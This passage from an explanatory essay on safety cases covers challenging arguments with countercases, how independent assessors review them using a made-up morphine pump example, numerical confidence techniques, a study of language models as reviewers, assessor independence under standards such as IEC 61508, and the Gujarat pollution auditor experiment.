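| True rate of dangerous doses | Chance of none in 400 entries |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 67% |
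| 1 in 100 | 2% |

The clean result is almost certain if the claim is true, which makes the study look convincing. But it is also quite likely if the pump is ten times worse than claimed, with a true rate of 1 in 1,000. The measure is only about 0.18 against that rate. It rises to about 0.96 against a rate of 1 in 100, so the study rules out a very bad keypad. The manufacturer would need about 4,000 clean entries to get a similarly strong result against 1 in 1,000.

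In most cases, Bloomfield and Rushby don't recommend calculating these numbers and think rough judgements such as low, medium and high are enough. In their example, engineers need to know whether their method of judging test results is sound, and the evidence is that it worked well on the previous version of the system. This evidence seems fairly strong until someone asks whether the requirements have changed. If they have changed even a little, the old results don't show how well the method works on the new requirements, and without more information Bloomfield and Rushby put the measure at zero.

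The author of the pump's case could then record defeaters like these:

- The nurses worked in a quiet room. This undercuts the study, since wards are noisy and full of interruptions.
- The pump correctly refuses anything above 12 milligrams an hour. It would pass this test whether or not it stopped a nurse from typing 10 instead of 1, so the test is no evidence about that mistake.
- A hospital that tried out a prototype reported that a nurse had typed 10 instead of 1.0 and the pump had accepted it. This is a rebutting defeater if the dose was dangerous and the claim is that such errors almost never get through, although one report can't establish the rate.

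Bloomfield and Rushby also want each step of reasoning to be deductive wherever possible, so that the sub-claims guarantee the claim above them. To achieve this, the author usually has to add a claim that the list of sub-claims is complete, and find evidence for it. In the morphine pump example, looking for that evidence might well have reminded the author of the patient's button.

The most demanding step is to write a countercase, which is an assurance case for the negation of the top claim. For the pump, it has to argue that the risk of a harmful overdose is not acceptably low:

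1. Colleagues and patients often interrupt nurses while they programme pumps.
2. An interrupted nurse sometimes leaves out a decimal point and types 10 instead of 1.0.
3. The pump accepts 10 milligrams an hour, because its limit is 12.
4. That rate can kill a patient who is not used to morphine.
5. Nothing else on the ward reliably catches the mistake in time.

The author now tries to defeat the countercase. The third step is certainly true and the fourth is well supported, so the author's best hope is to find evidence against one of the other steps. If there is none, the manufacturer should change the pump. The manufacturer might make the pump require a second nurse to confirm any rate above 4 milligrams an hour, and then repeat the study with interruptions. The original case contained all the facts about the limit, but its author had no particular reason to combine them this way.

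Hawkins (2025) proposes something similar, but he would rather improve how companies work than add new notations. In his approach, the person writing the argument stops after each level to look for challenges and deal with them before continuing. The top claim in his insulin pump example is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and he presents this as something to assess rather than assume. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who investigated the loss of the Nimrod, wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases" for much the same reason.

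*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) later made this kind of challenge one of four ways to assess a case, along with logical soundness, probability and the risks that remain.

These methods should help most against honest bias. They do little against selective disclosure, since a company that hides a study is unlikely to enter it in a log of defeaters. They may also give authors a new way to win over the reviewer, by listing many weak objections and defeating them all. An author who believes the pump is safe may write a weak countercase without meaning to, which is one reason to have a second team write it.

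### Do safety cases make anything safer?

Supporters sometimes point to the North Sea, where Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, writes that major accidents used to recur but have ceased since the safety case regime began. But after Piper Alpha, Britain also gave offshore safety to a new regulator and required specific measures such as refuges, so it is hard to say which change helped. The absence of a rare event is also weak evidence. If a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha would otherwise happen once every 25 years on average, there would be a better than one in three chance of seeing none in 25 years even if safety cases did nothing.

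Smaller accidents are more frequent and might be more informative. The campaigning magazine *Hazards* reported HSE figures from December 2010 in which offshore hydrocarbon releases rose from 61 to 85. The head of HSE's offshore division called such releases a key indicator of how well the industry was managing the risk of a major accident. Neither a bad year nor a quiet decade is enough to show whether the regime worked.

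Acheampong and colleagues describe the evidence for an improved safety record as scanty. They used regression to study offshore outcomes from 1995 to 2011, controlling for the type of installation, its location, water depth, production and oil prices. This method is much better than comparing two years. But their data start after the regulations took effect in 1993, so no analysis of them can compare the industry with and without safety cases.

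A 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra is more encouraging. Wilkinson quotes its conclusion that there was "good support" for the view that the regulations improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some organisations had never thought about their operations in such a structured way. Views on whether safety culture and communication had improved were mixed but generally positive, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. These findings fit the idea that authors learn something from writing the argument. But Vectra was reviewing "perceived benefits and disadvantages", as its title says, and people who have spent months on a safety case may want to believe that it was worthwhile.

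Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases at the University of York, say there is only weak evidence that the cases are valuable. The main study they found, a 2017 report for NASA, relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. They dismiss accounts of successful big projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. They point out that hardly anyone has measured the effect of most other safety activities either, and they don't conclude that safety cases are useless. They reject some criticisms, such as the claim that companies write safety cases only at the end of development, but they consider the worry about confirmation bias credible.

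There is even less evidence on whether a manufacturer's authors are more biased than anyone else would be. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) says that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. It also reports an experiment on a narrower question, whether the choice of notation affects the argument. Another contributor to the *NYTimes* thread suggested testing which errors reviewers are good at finding, and whether an explicit argument helps or hinders them. Testing authors would be fairly simple. Researchers could give two groups of engineers the same results from the nurses' study, including the two bad entries, and ask one group to show that the pump is safe and the other to find out whether it is. They could then count how many in each group report the bad entries. There appear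 to be few controlled studies of this kind, if any.

Testing whether safety cases improve safety is much harder. Habli and colleagues say the useful question is whether safety cases do better than the alternatives, and in what circumstances. They see little sense in asking whether safety cases have any effect at all, since safety cases at least cost money that a company could spend on other safety work.

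Habli and colleagues sketch a study of aircraft software that compares a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log and the documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to assess the engineers' understanding of how software failures contribute to hazards, then count safety events caused by software over five years of operation. One plausible hypothesis is that a more rigorous argument makes little difference for familiar wheel-brake software, but reduces accidents and near misses for software that taxis an unmanned aircraft autonomously.

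Such a study would be expensive, and managers are unlikely to pay for the same assurance work twice so that researchers can compare the results. Habli and colleagues therefore expect to learn more by observing real projects closely. One finding they imagine is that safety cases help only when their authors expect the regulator to review them rigorously. This finding would support Wilkinson's remedy, but it would also make Leveson's worry about the shortage of capable regulators more serious.

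## How does an assessor examine an argument that someone else wrote?

An assessor usually has less time than the authors of a safety case and knows much less about the product. Tim Kelly, who described the Sellafield redesigns, proposed a method of review in 2007 that splits the work into four stages. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, summarise them roughly as follows:

1. Understand the argument by finding each claim and tracing it to its evidence.
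2. Check the structure for errors such as circular reasoning, claims with no support and evidence with no clear purpose.
3. Check that the wording is complete and unambiguous.
4. Criticise the argument, by deciding whether the premises are enough to support the conclusion and looking for defeaters.

The stages get harder, and each depends on the one before, since a reviewer can't sensibly attack an argument without knowing what it is.

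Kelly's stages deal with the argument itself. *Independent Safety Assessment of Safety Arguments* (Froome, 2005) covers more of the assessor's job, including work outside the document. Froome, of the British safety consultancy Adelard, helped write the 1991 defence standard that introduced independent assessors to British military projects. The drafters called the role "independent safety assessor", but a steering committee later changed the last word to "auditor", and he says this has confused people ever since. An auditor in the ordinary sense checks whether a company followed its plans. Froome thinks this can't be enough, because safety is a property of the equipment and not of the process that produced it.

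He divides the typical top-level safety argument into four claims:

- The safety requirements correctly define what "safe" means for this system.
- The system meets those requirements.
- The manufacturer and the users will keep it safe throughout its life.
- The assumptions behind the case are true.

The assessor examines the support for each claim and judges whether it is complete and correct. Suppose, again with made-up details, that the maker of the morphine pump submits a 300-page case containing six mistakes, each of which calls for a different kind of check.

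### Working out what the argument is

Froome says that many safety cases contain only an implicit argument, so the assessor has to piece it together. Kelly calls this "industrial archaeology". He warns that reviewers of a large case may comment on its presentation and never get to the reasoning.

A diagram can make an argument easier to examine. SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) defines the Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety arguments. The main claim goes at the top, and arrows lead down through sub-claims to the evidence. Boxes at the sides hold definitions and other context. Authors can also add a "strategy", a note explaining how a set of sub-claims supports the claim above. They may leave the note out, but according to the standard there is always some strategy behind the step. An assessor who has to guess it should ask the manufacturer whether the guess is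 right. Otherwise the assessor may supply a better reason than the authors had, and approve an argument the manufacturer never made.

The manufacturer writes in chapter 3 that a timer halts the pump whenever the software hangs, and in chapter 9, on battery life, that the timer switches off when the pump runs on its battery. Neither passage looks wrong on its own. When the assessor draws the argument as a diagram and puts both passages under the same claim, they can see that the timer doesn't protect the patient while a porter wheels the bed to the X-ray department with the pump on its battery.

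### Circles and vague words

The assessor can now look at the argument's structure. One claim is that the remaining software bugs are harmless, because the timer will halt the pump if a bug makes the software hang. Another claim, a hundred pages later, is that the timer is reliable, because none of the remaining bugs can interfere with it. Each claim supports the other, and neither has separate evidence. This circularity is hard to notice in prose but easy to see in a diagram, where the arrows form a loop, which isn't allowed in the notation.

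Checking the wording takes more knowledge of the product. The manufacturer claims that the mechanism delivers the programmed rate to within 5 per cent, but doesn't say over what period. A pump programmed for 2 milligrams an hour could deliver all of it in the first minute and nothing for the next 59, and its hourly average would still be exactly right. The engineers who measured the flow may have thought the period too obvious to mention. Kelly notes that authors often assume their reviewers know as much about the system as its developers do.

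The SCSC doesn't ask authors to define every term, since some terms mean the same thing to everyone involved. Misunderstanding is a greater danger in a large case with many authors. Rushby stresses that those who write a sub-claim and those who rely on it elsewhere must interpret it the same way, and he doubts that existing notations ensure this.

### Does the conclusion follow?

In Kelly's last stage, the assessor assumes that the premises are true and asks whether they are enough to support the conclusion. The notation standard lists six attributes to consider: coverage, dependency, definition, directness, relevance and robustness. To check coverage, the assessor asks whether the premises address the whole conclusion. Rushby gives the example of an argument that an aircraft component is safe because it is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two. This argument works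 only if there are no other modes of operation.

The fourth mistake in the pump's safety argument is to treat two safeguards as independent. If the drug starts to run freely, a clamp closes the line and an alarm calls a nurse. According to the argument, each of these fails once in 1,000 times, so both will fail together only once in a million. This multiplication would be correct if the failures were independent, but the clamp and the alarm both respond to the same flow sensor, which fails once in 10,000 times. When it does, neither safeguard works. The true rate of double failure is therefore at least 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the claimed rate, although the figures for the clamp and the alarm may both be correct.

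Most inferences in a safety case are harder to judge than this one because they are inductive, and Rushby says there is no satisfactory or generally agreed way to assess inductive arguments. The assessor has to decide how much doubt about the conclusion is acceptable.

### Behind the evidence

A reference to a test report shows that the report exists, but the assessor also needs to check whether it supports the claim above it. SCSC recommend that the lowest claim in each branch state exactly which property of the evidence the argument relies on, which makes this check easier.

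The pump's manufacturer claims that the clamp fails once in 1,000 closures, and supports this with a report of 2 failures in 5,000 closures, a better rate of 1 in 2,500. The assessor asks for the raw data, which show that technicians closed each of 50 new clamps 100 times and that both failures happened after the ninetieth closure. In the last ten closures of each clamp, the rate was 2 in 500, or 1 in 250. Two failures are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that the clamp wears out. A hospital might use the same clamp for years, so the manufacturer should run a longer test.

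A manufacturer might refuse to hand over such data, arguing that an auditor should not analyse it. Froome says this refusal is unacceptable if the assessor judges the data essential to the argument.

### What the author left out

Even a careful reader of the document can miss a hazard that its writers never thought of. Many such omissions start in the requirements, the part of the argument for which Froome gives his most detailed checks. The questions about the pump are additions to his list.

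| What the assessor examines | Froome's checks | A question about the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements in the contract | Whether they are correct, complete, consistent, achievable and in line with standards and law; whether the contract covers the evidence that later arguments will need | Will the clamp's supplier have to provide its raw test data? |
| The analysis that produced the requirements | Check the analysis, review the reports, audit the process and attend some of the meetings | Did anyone who has worked on a ward take part? |
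| The criteria for acceptable risk | Compare them with the regulator's guidance and with similar projects | Do makers of similar pumps accept the same rate of overdoses? |
| The description of the system and its surroundings | Whether it is full enough for a reader to understand the safety argument | Who else is in the room with the patient? |

The last question leads to the sixth mistake in the pump's argument. Patients who have had a lot of morphine get drowsy and stop pressing the button, which gives them some protection against an overdose. A visitor who presses it for a sleeping patient, out of kindness, removes this protection. The whole argument rests on the unwritten assumption that only the patient would press the button. Even if this assumption had been written down, the assessor would still have had to check it, because an assumption in this notation is a statement made without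 supporting argument.

Assessors can find omissions by starting with a claim of their own, such as "Only the patient can trigger an extra dose", and searching the case for anything that supports it. This method depends on the assessor's experience, since the assessor has to think of a claim that the authors didn't.

### The assessor's own analyses

To find out whether the timer switches off on battery power, the assessor can unplug a pump, make its software hang and see what happens. Even a perfect reading of the 300 pages would not settle this, because one of the two passages could be out of date.

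Froome expects assessors to work mostly through expert review of documents and separate analyses, and less through traditional auditing. During design and manufacture, an assessor may build a separate model of hardware or software reliability and compare its estimate with the manufacturer's. Assessors also often analyse how people will use the system. They may interview staff at every level and watch them work, and during a day on a ward they might well see a visitor press the button.

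A separate analysis is only as independent as its inputs. If the assessor's model of the pump uses the manufacturer's figure for the clamp, it will reproduce the manufacturer's mistake about wear. The assessor also cannot repeat all the work, so they have to choose to check the parts of the argument where an error would matter most or seems most likely.

### Explaining the problem without writing the answer

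After the assessor finds the shared sensor, the manufacturer may well ask them to correct that section. Froome calls this a classic problem and says the assessor should refuse, because anyone who rewrites part of the safety argument takes ownership of it. At the next review, the assessor would be judging their own reasoning.

Froome acknowledges that an assessor who rejected the section and said nothing else would not be much help, so he allows some kinds of advice. The assessor can say why the work is unacceptable, give an opinion on whether a proposed type of argument would be acceptable in general, and show how to revise the work by pointing to published standards, papers or similar projects. He suggests that one possible test is whether the advice is general and helps the project make its own decision.

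For the pump, the assessor could write that the clamp and the alarm are not independent because both use the flow sensor, and cite a standard on common-cause failures. The manufacturer would then have to decide whether to add a second sensor, redesign the alarm or accept a higher failure rate. If the assessor specified the second sensor and wrote the paragraph saying that it solved the problem, there would be no independent person left to check that claim.

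The line between assessing an argument and helping to write it is blurry in practice. A full explanation of what is wrong sometimes leaves only one sensible way to fix it. A manufacturer can also learn from general advice what to write to satisfy a particular reviewer. Froome expected advice to become more important as goal-based standards spread, because they need much more interpretation than prescriptive ones. Assessors may therefore find it hardest to avoid shaping the argument under goal-based standards, which depend most on their judgement.

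### Would another assessor agree?

Ideally, different auditors would always reach the same result on the same assurance case. Adler and Klaes (2022) start from this ideal in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, which reports on ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI. The project discussed assurance cases for autonomous machinery with people from industry, accident insurers, standards bodies and elsewhere. It found that there were no objective criteria for accepting a case, although published procedures can guide auditors in carrying out an assessment.

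Traditional machinery standards avoid some of this difficulty by having engineers work out how dangerous a failure would be, look up the corresponding level in a table and apply the measures listed there. Adler and Klaes think this will hardly work for machine learning. At the most demanding level, a safety function may fail only once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands, but models for common classification tasks typically get between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 cases wrong. The standards also don't specify how effective any measure against software faults has to be, so a committee could not easily choose equivalent measures for AI. Auditors therefore have to judge individual arguments, and very few people have a strong background in both safety engineering and data science.

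Adler and Klaes suggest that regulators could fix the first steps of the argument, as in the templates discussed earlier. This would probably make auditors' decisions more alike. But the project's finding came from a discussion and doesn't show how often auditors disagree.

There is a little experimental evidence on how consistently people judge arguments. In a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) describe an experiment by Cyra and Górski with 31 master's students. Three groups, each given a different kind of argument step, judged how strongly the conclusion followed, given stated levels of confidence in the premises. They later judged some of the same steps again. A student's first and second answers typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points on a five-point scale, depending on the kind of step.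 A student might have "very high" confidence in a conclusion on one occasion and only the next level down on another. Experienced assessors may be more consistent. The experiment also can't show whether the students were right, because consistent answers can still be wrong.

Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) invited 45 people with experience of real systems to take part in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* and interviewed the nine who agreed, for 45 to 60 minutes each. Two were assessors at a US federal certifying agency. Seven of the nine said that the clear structure of a safety case helped developers and assessors to communicate. One of the assessors explained that the agency could describe problems more precisely. In a follow-up survey, participants rated navigating large cases as the most important difficulty. Some also worried that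 manufacturers could overlook or omit aspects of safety.

These interviews help identify where reviewers struggle, but nobody tested whether the two assessors found the flaws in the cases they read. The people who accepted the invitation may also have been unusually interested in safety cases.

Clients have trouble judging assessors too. When Froome wrote, Britain had only one third-party scheme for certifying assessors' competence, and very few people had registered. He preferred teams of assessors, partly because the members can review one another's work. He also advised clients to check how much of the safety argument an assessor had covered. An assessor who read the chapter on the clamp but missed the shared sensor would still pass this check.

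### Putting a number on confidence

If assessors can't agree on words such as "convincing", they could instead rate each piece of evidence and use a formula to combine the ratings into a numerical measure of confidence in the top claim.

Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques of this kind from fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian networks, which represent the argument as a set of linked conditional probabilities. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a related method, which separates evidence against a claim from lack of evidence, and one took weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each paper's own example, then changed it slightly to see whether the answer still made sense. They found counterexamples to nine techniques. Two of the other three had no worked example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce, and the third had an unsuitable one.

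One counterexample applies a technique by Ayoub, Chang, Sokolsky and Lee to the claim that engineers have dealt with all 21 of a system's hazards. The technique calculates how sufficient the evidence is for this claim and how much uncertainty remains.

| Version of the argument | Sufficiency | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 21 hazards, with fairly good evidence for all | 0.801 | 0.099 |
| 21 hazards, with very poor evidence for one | 0.765 | 0.096 |
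| The same system and evidence, but with 19 of the hazards described as one | 0.079 | 0.868 |

In the second row, the poor evidence barely affects the result because the good evidence for the other hazards outweighs it, yet a single uncontrolled hazard can kill someone. In the third row, confidence falls sharply because the engineers described the same dangers under fewer headings. A manufacturer could therefore improve its score by splitting its hazards into smaller ones.

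Another technique gives too little weight to the possibility of omitted hazards. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the rating for the completeness of the hazard analysis from 99.9 per cent to 0.1 per cent, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90 per cent to 86 per cent. An assessor who used this technique on the pump could have almost no confidence that the manufacturer had listed every hazard and still report that the pump was very probably safe.

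The published evidence in favour of the techniques was thin. In the student experiment, the technique's answers differed from the students' by 0.66 to 1.10 points, about as much as the students were inconsistent with themselves. Graydon and Holloway call this encouraging, but Cyra and Górski had used the same data to set the technique's parameters and to test it. Supporters of another technique showed a presentation to 21 safety experts and asked whether the technique would lead to more accurate assessments. Thirteen agreed or strongly agreed and eight were neutral, but they had no data on accuracy, so their answers can't really show that the technique improves it.

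A counterexample shows that a technique can go wrong, but not how often it will. Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect formula may still do better on average than unaided judgement, but say it would take controlled experiments or historical studies to show this. Without such evidence, they see no plausible justification for relying on any of these techniques to decide which critical systems to use. The evidence for unaided judgement is hardly better, but readers who see a figure such as 86 per cent may forget how little anyone knows about how accurate it is.

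### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could carry out Kelly's four stages. They gave four models written versions of four published assurance cases, including one for a patient-controlled painkiller pump and one for part of Baidu's self-driving software. Each model reviewed each case separately for each stage, using three types of prompt. The first only described the stage, the second added step-by-step instructions, and the third also included an example of a human review. They ran each combination five times, producing 960 reviews.

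One of the researchers then rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on how informative, coherent and useful it was, following guidelines worked out with a colleague. The scores below are averages for the prompts that included both instructions and an example.

| Model | All stages and measures | Usefulness on structure | Usefulness on criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.95 | 1.90 | 3.00 |
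| GPT-4.1 | 2.19 | 2.35 | 3.15 |
| GPT-4o | 2.49 | 2.55 | 3.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.53 | 3.50 | 3.55 |

Three of the models were clearly more useful for checking structure than for criticising the argument, the stage that requires the most knowledge of the product. In the pump case, DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified that the claim about preventing too large an infusion had no support. Gemini instead flagged the claim about too small an infusion, which did have support, apparently because the two claims shared a label. All four models sometimes missed unsupported claims and sometimes reported problems that did not exist. They also flagged documents that the cases cited but the researchers had been unable to provide.

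The models also rated the cases, with averages mostly around 3 on a scale from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). But they agreed on individual cases only about as much as would be expected by chance. On a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is roughly chance, they scored between −0.16 and 0.15. Two models could therefore give a manufacturer opposite verdicts on the same argument.

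The scores don't show what proportion of the real flaws the models found, because there was no agreed list of flaws to compare the reviews with. They also don't show whether a model is better or worse than a person, because no human assessors reviewed the same cases. They are one researcher's opinion of how good the reviews were, and a review can be informative, coherent and apparently useful but still miss the most important mistake. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

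The cases were also small. The morphine pump's case had 27 elements, whereas Yu and colleagues say that a safety case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. A model could be most helpful with a case of that size, for instance by finding contradictions between distant passages, but this experiment didn't test that. A better test would plant known mistakes, like the six in the pump's case, in full-length cases and give the same cases to models and experienced assessors. Researchers could then count the mistakes each found and the false alarms each raised. False alarms matter because somebody has to investigate them, and Yu and colleagues warn that filtering the models' reviews by hand could make assurance more expensive.

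## How independent is an assessor whom the manufacturer chooses and pays?

An assessor who finds all six mistakes in the pump's safety case still has to report them, often to the manufacturer that is paying for the work. Independence has several parts, and an assessor can have some of them without the others. The table compares three people who might check the pump.

| Part of independence | The manufacturer's own safety department | A consultancy the manufacturer hires | An FDA reviewer |
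|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Works for the manufacturer | Works for another company | Works for the government |
| Money | The manufacturer pays | The manufacturer pays | The government pays, partly from set fees that manufacturers owe whatever the result |
| Appointment | The manufacturer chooses | The manufacturer chooses | The agency chooses |
| Access to information | Potentially everything | Whatever the contract allows | What the manufacturer submits and what inspectors find |
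| Freedom to publish | Very little | Whatever the contract allows | The agency publishes a summary but protects trade secrets |
| Power to stop the pump | Only if managers grant it | Usually none | The agency can refuse clearance |

The consultancy looks more independent than the safety department because its staff have a different employer, but they know that the manufacturer can hire a more agreeable consultancy next time. Their independence also depends on how much income they would lose. A firm that earns 2 per cent of its income from the pump maker can risk a disagreement more easily than one that earns 60 per cent. The safety department has by far the best access to inside information. If the manufacturer hid the study in which it interrupted the nurses, somebody in that department may well know about it.

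### Person, department, organisation

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, requires a more independent assessor when a system's failure could do more harm. The required independence depends partly on the safety integrity level (SIL), a grade of how reliably a safety function has to work. For a function needed only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, SIL 1 covers failure rates from 1 in 10 demands down to 1 in 100. Each higher level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4.

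*Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003), written for the US government's institute for occupational safety, adapts the standard's 1998 edition to mining machinery and uses only the first three levels.

| Level | Likely result if the function fails in a mine | Highly recommended assessor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | An injury that needs no emergency treatment | An independent person |
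| SIL 2 | A serious injury | An independent person or department |
| SIL 3 | A life-threatening injury | An independent department or a third party |

An independent person has no part in the work under assessment and no direct responsibility for it, but may work in the same department as the people doing it. An independent department is separate from the departments that do the work. A third party, which the standard calls an independent organisation, has separate management and resources. Under Sammarco and Fries's definition, it can be a division or subsidiary of the same company. Omron's *Is there any correlation between the level of independence required* cites a note in the standard that lets a company use its own staff as the independent organisation if they are separate enough from the developers. A small company may need someone from outside even to serve as the independent person.

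The 2010 edition still offers a choice of two grades of independence at some levels, as the table in Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* shows. Reasons to choose the higher grade include a complex or novel design, new technology and a lack of experience with similar products. SIL 4 calls for an independent organisation.

These grades describe the assessor's place in an organisation chart. The definitions don't mention who chooses or pays the assessor, so a consultancy with a single client could qualify for the top grade. The grade also depends on the SIL, which comes from a hazard analysis the manufacturer may have done itself. If the analysis understates the danger, the manufacturer gets a lower SIL and a less independent assessor. Sammarco and Fries recommend an early assessment that would catch a wrong SIL, but they let the manufacturer decide whether to have one.

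The assessor's power is also limited. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), a guide from a British industry group, says that assessors recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection, and describes the assessment as feedback for senior management. IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industries, is looser about independence. Nunns's *The art of assessing functional safety through the supply chain* says the standard doesn't tie the assessor's independence to the SIL.

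European rail law puts more emphasis on the assessor's credentials. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013*, which Britain has kept in amended form, requires an assessment body to examine both how a company managed the risks of a change to the railway and the results. The assessment body must meet published criteria, and ERA's *Recognition* describes an arrangement in which either an accreditation body or another national body can confirm that it does. But unless the law already designates an assessment body, the company that wants the change appoints its own. The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, is closer to IEC 61508. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association, says that compliance at the higher safety levels requires an assessment, with more independence required as the level rises.

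### The British defence assessor

The assessor's position in British defence shows that some of these parts can be present without the others. Froome and his colleague Robin Bloomfield based the role on their experience in the safety department of Britain's state electricity generator. That department was independent of the operating staff up to board level and dealt with the nuclear regulator. Defence had no statutory regulator, so they meant the new assessor to do some of a regulator's work as well.

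The assessor never got a regulator's powers. By 2005 the project team leader, normally the duty holder, asked for the assessor's opinion on the safety case but could overrule it. The project usually hired the assessor, though sometimes the contractor building the equipment did. The assessor was supposed to examine the work of both, so its client was always one of the parties it was examining.

Froome sees a risk on each side of this contract. An assessor who thinks the project team dislikes the assessment may hesitate to pursue a problem. But the team may hesitate to dismiss a bad assessor because it fears being accused of attacking the assessor's independence. Formal independence can therefore protect an incompetent assessor as well as an honest one. The assessor also needs the contractor's cooperation to get information, and the equipment's future users may want the assessor as an ally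 when they ask the project team for a change.

Some rules partly made up for the assessor's lack of power. The assessor had a right and a duty to raise serious concerns directly with the procurer or contractor, even about matters outside the contract, and to take unresolved concerns to the safety authorities. Some of the ministry's safety offices would arbitrate if the two sides could not agree. Project leaders also had a reason to consider written objections carefully, since they would presumably have to explain after an accident why they had overruled one.

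For ships, the ministry required an assessor from an independent company, or at least one with separate management up to board level. Froome's own informal test is more revealing. He asks whether a searching assessment helps or harms the assessor's career prospects. By that test, an employee whose director promotes people for finding problems could be more independent than a consultant from a separate company.

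Project teams can put pressure on assessors without threatening them. Nunns, who works for the engineering company ABB, warns that teams may draw assessors into discussions of detailed corrections, deadlines and costs. An assessor who has helped a team keep to its schedule may then find it harder to reject the design. Nunns recommends a written code of conduct, under which assessors give advice only if it cannot compromise their independence. An honest assessor can cite the code to resist pressure, but the manufacturer still decides whether to hire that assessor again.

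### The best experts often have a conflict of interest

Few people know enough about a specialised product to find its less obvious faults, and most of them probably earn their living from it. The people who best understand the flow sensor in the morphine pump are likely to be its designers, the supplier's engineers and the engineers who design sensors for rival pumps, all of whom have a stake in the result of the assessment.

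Froome thinks a contractor may reasonably refuse an assessor from a competitor, even one who signs a confidentiality agreement, because the assessor can't unlearn what the work reveals. He accepts that the project may then struggle to find someone who knows the field. Suppliers' staff pose a similar problem. In 2020 the ISA WG, a British working group on safety assurance, held a seminar on whether independence was overrated. One participant, who had worked on a system for 20 years, worried that the only really competent people were somewhere in the supply chain. The reply was that contracts with suppliers can provide for their help and protect their independence, but not without some trade-off.

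The shortage can also determine who does the assessment. Nunns writes that whether a company has competent people in-house might determine how independent its assessor is.

The conflict between independence and understanding of the product is probably worst for new technology. IEC 61508 treats novelty as a reason for more independence, but the people who built a new product may be almost the only ones who understand it. An outsider who doesn't realise that the clamp and the alarm share a sensor will approve the safety case, as will an insider who notices and keeps quiet. The outsider's approval may do more harm because readers will trust it more.

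Dividing the work can help. The manufacturer's designers can explain how the sensor works without a say in the verdict. An engineer from a rival company can list the ways such sensors usually fail without seeing the confidential design. Retired engineers, academics and hospital physicists may have fewer conflicts, though their knowledge can be out of date or too general. The independent assessor still has to understand enough to tell whether the experts' answers make sense, so a client can't solve the problem by hiring someone who is honest but lacks that understanding.

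### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when clients choose and pay their checkers comes from Gujarat, India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed this arrangement for some factories but not others.

Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court had required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visited each plant in three seasons, measured pollutants in its smoke and waste water, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the scheme required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator decertify firms for inaccurate reports.

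But each plant hired and paid its own auditor and could shop around. Control plants in the study reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and ran through 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a reform with four parts:

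1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random 20 per cent of the readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and used the same methods in the same places.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

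Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of the control plants without warning the auditors. The results are especially clear for fine particles in boiler smoke. Auditors reported that only 7 per cent of control plants exceeded the legal limit, whereas the re-checks found that 59 per cent did. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

| | Control plants | Reformed plants |
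|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checks in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: how much more often auditors reported compliance than re-checks did | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The re-checks did not cluster just below the limit, as they would have if plants had really been aiming for that level to save money. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, but the remaining cluster of particle readings shows that some continued.

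Some audit firms worked in both groups, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. Their reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new rules. This is strong evidence that the rules changed the auditors' behaviour, because the comparison is within the same firms and so better firms joining the reformed group can't explain the difference.

The reformed plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the control plants. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the worst polluters accounted for nearly all of it. The proportion of readings within the limits hardly changed. This pattern probably arose because the regulator seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for small violations, but did so more than 70 per cent of the time when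 pollution was over ten times the limit.

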